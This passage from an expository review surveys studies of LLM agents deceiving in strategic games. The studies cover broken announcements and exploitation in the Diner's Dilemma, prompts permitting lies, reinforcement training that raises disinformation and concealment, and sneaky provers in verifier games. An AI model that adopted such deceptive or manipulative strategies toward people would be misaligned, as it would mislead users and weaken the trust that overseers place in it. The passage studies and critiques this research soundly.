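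Where agents broke announcements most often, they had already written down a different intention in more than 90% of cases. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, at 4.5%. Shi and colleagues call such cases premeditated, but caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the act. Their procedure adds to the doubt because it asked each agent to plan both an action and an announcement, which suggests to the agent that the two could differ. It also showed the agent its plan again before it announced and before it acted. A model that merely kept its answers consistent with the text in front of it would therefore appear to have premeditated the breach. The experimenter could test this by replacing or removing the plan and seeing whether the act changes. In the one-shot study, where nobody asked for a plan, agents seldom mentioned breaking a promise in their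 explanations.

An agent may also break its announcement without misleading anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill. The published payoffs fit a simple rule: everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap meal, and each expensive meal adds 5 to the payoff of the diner who orders it, then lowers all five diners' payoffs by 1.2. A diner who orders the expensive meal therefore gains 3.8, whatever the others order, and the other four lose 4.8 in total. If all five order it, each earns 2.

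GPT-5.2 agents announced "cheap" and ordered "expensive" in almost every round. They earned 2.00 each, and their trust in one another stayed near the minimum, so the announcements were close to babbling. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, so counting broken announcements doesn't distinguish the two groups. But the Llama agents announced "expensive" and ordered "cheap", which earned them 2.99.

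Exploitation was clearer in mixed groups. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82, while the others averaged 2.37, and ten rounds of experience didn't close the gap. Both averages are consistent with the GPT-5.2 agents always ordering the expensive meal and the Llama agent ordering the cheap one about 31% of the time. The same calculation gives 52% for a Llama agent among four Claude agents. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

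Groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents became more honest. In the first round about 90% of their announcements were false, but by the fourth none were, because the agents had learned to announce that they would not cooperate. They ordered the expensive meal throughout and earned 2.00 each.

### What messages do to play

A message can change what players do even when nobody has to believe it. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play four two-action games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. The games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, to Harmony, in which cooperating is always better for both. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

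Much of the effect of messages came from making the models switch actions less often. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 switched at every opportunity in 91.5% of its runs, even in Harmony, where switching only reduces reward. An agent choosing at random with fixed probabilities would switch at most half the time on average. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite 3.3, but by 15 for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3. They also raised average payoffs by between 0.4 and 1.0 per round, depending on the game.

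The messages' content seems to matter as well as their presence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Lorè and colleagues found a component of Qwen's and Falcon's internal activity that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from those about self-interest. When they removed it during play, the agents switched more often. No weights changed during the games, so the messages stabilised the models' existing behaviour through the prompt alone.

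In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) let each agent send only ten numbers of up to three digits, with no assigned meaning, instead of words. Each agent's prompt gave it a cooperative or selfish personality that the other agent couldn't see. For comparison, they told some agents to produce random numbers without trying to communicate, and in other games the program inserted truly random ones.

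All four models tested used a small set of numbers in their messages, often values from the payoff table. In one-shot games, the agents' choices depended on numbers that an agent had generated but not on the inserted noise. By Lowe and colleagues' standards, this is evidence of both signalling and listening. The effect of messages on cooperation varied between models, though messages tended to reduce cooperation in pairs that included a selfish agent. In repeated games, the models usually used fewer different numbers as the history in the prompt grew. Both players in a pair ran on the same model, so they may have shared associations with certain numbers from the start. Pairing different models would show how much the players' understanding of each other's messages depends on any such associations.

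### Permission to lie and assigned objectives

A sentence in the prompt can change how often a language model deceives, much as a change in payoffs can for a reinforcement learner. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents build industry and armies, share a limited biosphere and declare whom they will attack next. Agents made some false declarations even without permission to lie, and they deceived more often when the prompt allowed it. The increase came mainly from bluffs and diversions, not from attacks on neighbours whom the agent had promised to leave alone.

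More lying didn't necessarily bring more success. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studies agents that bid against one another for work. When the prompt allowed deception rather than not mentioning it, the measured density of deception in the stronger models without extended reasoning rose from 0.36 to 0.62, but their win rate in multi-turn contests fell from 80% to 66%. A designer who wants to study profitable deception therefore shouldn't assume that allowing deception will make it profitable.

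The objective in the prompt can matter even more. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examines markets where an expert knows which treatment a consumer needs and the consumer doesn't. The expert always intended to provide the cheap treatment and charge the high price when the prompt told it to pursue self-interest. It did the same when the prompt stated no objective, which is evidence against treating such a prompt as neutral. In both cases, when no rules constrained the expert, consumers stayed away and the market collapsed. When the prompt told the models to value efficiency, almost all consumers took part. A liability rule that prohibited inadequate treatment brought consumers back whatever the objective.

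All these prompts make it fairly obvious that the model is in an experiment. The agents in the Diner's Dilemma were told that they were in "a strategic game" and had to maximise their outcome. A model may treat a false announcement there like a bluff at poker, and behave differently when it believes that someone will be hurt. The rates above are therefore poor estimates of how often the same models deceive users. Disguising the game would help but is hard. Lorè and colleagues left out the names of their games and presented them as business, environmental or social situations, yet a model could still recognise the classic payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The disguise also changes the results, as the five cases where messages made play significantly less stable all had a social or team setting.

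### Training senders by reinforcement

When training updates the weights, a language model becomes a learning sender in the full sense. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained one to change another model's opinion on debate topics. The sender writes a message, and the receiver, a fixed Llama-3.1-8B, then takes one of seven stances towards a claim. The sender's reward is

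r = v(a, ω) − v̂(μ₀),

where v(a, ω) is the value to the sender of the stance a in state ω, and v̂(μ₀) is what it would have got from the receiver's prior opinion. Suppose the stances are worth equal steps from 0 to 1. Moving a neutral receiver one step towards support then earns 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17, and moving it one step away costs the same.

After training, a sender with 3 billion parameters persuaded about as well as much larger models, and its skill carried over to receivers it had not trained against. Cheng and You present this as Bayesian persuasion, but the payoffs and the training fit a game without commitment better. The sender wants the same stance whether the claim is true or false, and it knows which it is before it writes. In such a game, a receiver that understood this would ignore the sender, as Rayco would ignore the school's letters.

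The receiver here cannot learn that because its weights are fixed, so it keeps responding to the sender's messages however unreliable they become. To check that the receiver reacted plausibly, Cheng and You had 45 people assess 149 conversations, and they found its changes of opinion reasonable in direction and size. This supports using the model as a stand-in for a reader who meets the sender for the first time, but it doesn't show how a reader with experience of the sender would respond.

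Training a language model to persuade can lead it to make false claims even when nobody has asked it to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences.

| What the training rewarded | Gain | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media engagement | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation |

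The increases occurred even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. They are relative to each model's starting rate, so the largest could reflect a small rise in a rare behaviour. Still, the reward depended only on the audience's response, so this is better evidence that models can learn deception from a task than an experiment with a bonus for misleading would be. El and Zou describe the pattern as competitive success gained by sacrificing alignment.

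How such training finds a lie depends on what the model already does. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. *Loyal Agents* (2026) gives the score for reply i as

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes replies with positive scores more likely. Suppose that one reply in eight contains a lie that earns 1, and the other seven are honest and earn 0. The lie scores about 2.65 and each honest reply about −0.38, so training pushes the model strongly towards lying. If all eight replies are honest and earn the same, they all score 0 and none is reinforced. A model that lies in 1% of its replies would produce at least one lie in only about 8% of groups of eight. A sender that stays honest through a short training run may therefore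 never have tried lying, much as Spence's workers may never try an unused certificate.

*Loyal Agents* applies the method to agents that negotiate for somebody else and have to protect that person's interests. A second language model plays the counterpart, and part of the agent's reward depends on what the counterpart infers from the conversation. This trains the agent to conceal information. The reward is similar to the belief-manipulation bonus for the red soldiers in Rescue the General, but it uses an actual listener's inferences instead of a formula that estimates the observer's belief. Because the counterpart doesn't learn, the agent may learn to exploit that one listener's weaknesses instead of keeping the secret.

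In a game with hidden roles, a player has to read others as well as influence them. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses one reward for inferring hidden facts from the discussion and another for changing what other players later believe or decide. Separating the two helps diagnose a player's weaknesses, because an impostor can win a vote without knowing who suspects it, and a good detective can fail to convince anyone. Neither reward is for winning, so the researchers separately assess how the rewards affect who wins.

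Urn learners observe the state directly, but a language model may say something false out of ignorance, which an experimenter also has to rule out before calling a trained sender a liar. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) checks what the model knows about a customer's entitlement before counting a false statement as a lie. The study then trains models by several methods, including GRPO, with rewards that favour either the business or honesty. The Llama models' scores on the knowledge check stayed between 0.67 and 0.73, so forgetting the facts would not by itself explain a change in their false statements. Each configuration had only two training seeds, and the researchers caution that a null result under these settings doesn't show that training can't change the behaviour.

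### Training the receiver too

Most of this work lacks a receiver that learns. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) includes one, in what amounts to a signalling game with two types of sender. A separate model first solves a problem. A "translator" then receives one of two roles with equal probability. It writes a convincing proof of the solver's answer in the faithful role, and of a wrong answer in the sneaky role. The verifier, which is the receiver, sees the proof and judges whether the answer is correct. The translator learns by reinforcement in both roles, while the verifier learns from labelled examples of correct and incorrect answers.

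The sneaky translator also receives the correct answer. Otherwise it would have to solve the problem itself to avoid proving the right answer by mistake, and a weak sneaky translator would make the verifier's task look easier than it is. The mimic games had this flaw when red's small network couldn't keep its answers stable.

Both types want the verifier to accept their proofs, and neither loses anything by writing one. Honest signalling is still possible if false answers have no sound arguments and the verifier learns to spot the flaws in the arguments offered for them. The proof then works like a certificate that only able applicants can obtain. If the verifier judged by fluency alone, neither type would have an advantage, and they would pool.

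The researchers prove a theorem for the version of the game in which the verifier commits to its standard first and the translator responds. The players are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator preserves the solver's answer and the verifier accepts that translator's proofs of correct answers and rejects every proof of a wrong one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn from correct labels. A used-car buyer, or the consumer who can't tell which treatment is necessary, may never receive such labels, even after the sale.
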